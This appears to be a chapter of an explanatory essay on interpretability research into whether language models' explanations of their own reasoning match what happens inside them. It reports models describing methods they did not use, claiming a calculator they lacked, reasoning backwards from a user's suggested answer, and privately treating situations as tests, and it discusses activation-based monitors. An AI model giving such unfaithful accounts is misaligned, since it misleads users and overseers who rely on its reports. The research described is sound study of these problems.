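The diagram for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other finds the last digit by adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. The paths then combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The diagram shows no carrying. The team found the same features when they traced the answer in the longer conversation, where the model went on to explain itself.

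The model's explanation is partly right, since the model does use a memorised fact about 6 and 9. The rest describes a method it doesn't seem to have used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process. People rarely write that they estimated a sum's size and looked up its last digit, so the model would have had few descriptions of its own method to imitate.

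Such a diagram describes the replacement, not the original model, so the team treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by interfering with the original. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which kept the correct tens digit but had the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. But when they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The two paths therefore seem to be real, but the simple explanation of how they work is incomplete.

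The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. One example was a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives the year of publication, 1995. When the team replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Follow-up questions to a person are meant to find the same kind of evidence, that a rule also governs other answers. The model has such a rule, but its explanation describes a different one.

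Ordinary follow-up questions might not have revealed this. Suppose the model sometimes answered 85 instead of 95. A child who forgot to carry would make that mistake, but so would a system that estimated the total a little too low and then chose the nearest number ending in 5. One more sum was enough to test the rule of the girl who always subtracted the smaller digit from the larger, but here the two methods can produce the same right answers and some of the same wrong ones.

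Someone who asks "How did you get that?" usually wants to know what happened. The model may have treated the question as a request to justify its answer, and carrying the 1 does justify 95. The question about the photographs is ambiguous in the same way. But if the model describes something other than what happened, its description is a poor guide to how it will handle the next problem.

The tracing has larger gaps than the diagram shows. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The replacement never copies the model perfectly, and it takes the model's "attention", the process that moves information from one word to another, as given instead of explaining it. The method could in principle have missed a carrying step, though the two visible paths would explain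 the answer without one.

### When the reasoning comes first

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum after answering. A model that writes out its steps first may use them. The same study found one example where the model did and two where it didn't. To find the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it took the square root of 64, and it did. To find the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to use a calculator, which it didn't have, and the diagram showed no sign of real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues think it was guessing.

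In the third example, the user asked for a calculation that involved multiplying the same cosine by 5, and mentioned having worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. According to the diagram, it got this figure by dividing the user's 4 by 5, so its reasoning ran backwards from the conclusion. (The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.76, so 0.8 would not strike a reader as absurd.)

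The team confirmed this with a test that requires no access to the model's internals. They changed the answer that the user claimed to have found. In the cosine problem, the model changed its steps to reach the new answer each time. In the square-root problem, its steps sometimes showed hesitation but always gave 8 as the square root of 64. Each written argument could look sound by itself, but comparing the model's responses to different suggested answers showed which argument depended on the suggestion, just as handing over the wrong photograph showed which reasons depended on the photograph.

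Chacón Sartori (2026, *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*) looked for wrong explanations in practical tasks, where models had to explain a machine's behaviour instead of their own. In one task, the models tried to improve how a compiler, which translates code for a computer, prepared programs to run. They could observe little of what determined the result, and their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. In the other task, they adjusted the settings used to train a machine-learning system and could observe more of what determined the result. Here their explanations were right 30 points more often than their actions succeeded.

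The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so coherence didn't help an observer tell a lucky success from a sound diagnosis. The size of the contrast is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the total difference of 61 points runs from 33 to 91, and there were only two kinds of task. Chacón Sartori counts an explanation as right if its stated mechanism matches the measured changes. A model could meet that standard and still have acted for some other reason, so he also requires a link between the explanation and the action.

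### A name that sounds familiar

The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku also traced how invented answers get through the mechanisms that should prevent them. Before developers train a model to be an assistant, it naturally invents answers. When the team gave the model the start of a sentence about which sport someone called Michael Batkin plays, without presenting it as a user's question, it continued with pickleball, and any sport would have been a reasonable continuation. But when a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a record of him.

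The team found a group of features that make this kind of apology more likely and are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the model recognises the name, other features, which the team labelled "known answer" and "known entity", suppress them. So when the user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the model answers "basketball" instead of apologising.

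To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

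It can go wrong when a name is familiar but the particular fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the team suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about Joshua Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it said it didn't know.

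Moscovitch's patient who confabulated about half-familiar Toronto landmarks behaved much the same way. In both cases, recognising a name seems to have allowed an answer before anything confirmed it was right. This explanation is more specific than saying that the speaker lacked knowledge, because it also explains why he didn't admit it.

By itself, the answer about Karpathy could also have been a reasoned error, because the paper is on his subject and a person could sincerely believe he wrote it. Asking separately who wrote the paper might show which it was, but not if the model named Karpathy every time. The internal evidence is useful even then, because the "known answer" features could be active without good reason however often the model repeated the same wrong answer.

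### A word the model did not choose

So far the models' accounts of themselves have looked like things they learned to say, unconnected to what happened inside them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found an exception. He points out that conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from confabulation, so he changed a model's internal activity, the equivalent of swapping a photograph, and checked whether its reports changed too.

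In one example, an experimenter asked a model what word a sentence about a crooked painting brought to mind. The experimenter filled in "bread" as the model's answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model said the word was an accident. It could have reached that answer by common sense, because "bread" has nothing to do with the painting.

Lindsey then repeated the conversation with one change. He took the pattern of activity that represents bread in the model and added it to the model's activity at a point before the answer. The visible text was the same, and "bread" fitted it just as badly, but the model now tended to accept the word as its own. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word didn't have this effect. So the model apparently used a trace of its earlier internal state, as well as the text, to judge whether it had meant to say "bread". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed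 the effect most strongly.

After accepting the word, the model explained why it had chosen it, for instance by describing a loose association between the painting and a story about bread. It invented this explanation, since the idea of bread had come from Lindsey. The report was therefore sensitive to what had been in the model's activity but wrong about how it got there. Similarly, P.S. was right that he had chosen the shovel but wrong about why.

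"Bread" is a far stranger answer than the other of two attractive faces, and a swap is harder to notice when the two things are similar, as Moses and Noah are. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that Claude is better at noticing swaps than the Swedish volunteers, who usually accepted the swapped photograph without any tampering with their brains. A closer comparison would replace the model's word with one that also suits a crooked painting, such as "nail".

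In the same study, models could sometimes, but not reliably, say that Lindsey had planted a concept and name it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected planted concepts at moderate rates and never reported one that wasn't there. The ability was strongest when the model was acting as an assistant, and it seemed to come mainly from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training also teaches models to give polished explanations, so a user can't treat every part of a self-report as equally good evidence.

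### Mary orders a cheeseburger

Internal evidence can also show that a model has detected a conflict that its answer doesn't mention. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) used 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from psychologists' research on how people read. The two stories in each pair differ in one passage. In one pair, Mary either doesn't care what she eats or has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, and in both versions she later orders a cheeseburger.

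All the models gave the critical sentence a lower probability when it clashed with the earlier passage. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two versions apart using the model's internal activity at the end of that sentence. The probe was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the end of the story, its accuracy had fallen sharply, to between 50 and 60% for the smaller models.

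When the researchers asked the models to rate how coherent each story was, from 1 to 7, most gave the two versions similar scores.

| Model | Average rating, coherent version | Average rating, incoherent version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion, with reasoning | 6.17 | 5.00 |
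| Llama 8 billion, trained to reason by DeepSeek-R1 | 6.17 | 5.97 |

The larger Llama was the best at detecting incoherence, but its average rating for the incoherent stories was still above the middle of the scale. Reasoning before answering helped one small model more than the other. The models' written reasoning often flagged harmless details instead of the real contradiction.

A successful probe shows that researchers can extract the information from the model's activity, not that the model uses it. The probe's failure at the end of the story doesn't show that the model has lost the information, because the model might still be able to look back at the sentence about the cheeseburger when it needs to. The probes were also worse at distinguishing contradictions from events that were merely unexpected, so part of what they detected may have been surprise, which a reader can feel without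 working out that a sentence contradicts an earlier one.

The stories contain two kinds of conflict that roughly match the two kinds of consistency. In 15 pairs, a character acts against a trait given in the story, as Mary does. In the other 10, an event doesn't suit the setting, such as a rainstorm on a holiday in the desert. The models were more sensitive to the second kind, while human readers show no such difference. General knowledge about deserts helps a reader notice the rainstorm, but a reader can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models relied more on general knowledge than on a representation of the story that they updated as they read. If so, a model that rarely contradicts common knowledge may still lose track of what it has just read. These were small or older models, so the ratings don't show how the best current ones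 would perform.

### Turning activity into words

Tracing one sum by hand takes a lot of work, and more recent tools are meant to be quicker to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first turns a snapshot of the model's activity into a description in ordinary language, and the second reconstructs the activity from that description alone. Both are rewarded more when the reconstruction is more accurate, so the description has to carry information about the original activity.

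Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so in its answer. Comparing its answers with one another might not have revealed this.

But the descriptions are also fluent text from a language model, so they raise the same problem as P.S.'s answer about the shed. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. A description could carry the right information in a misleading form, or add a plausible detail that doesn't harm the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

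Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and showing how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that should help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its answers and written reasoning may miss more.

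Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. In the same update, Lindsey cautions that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
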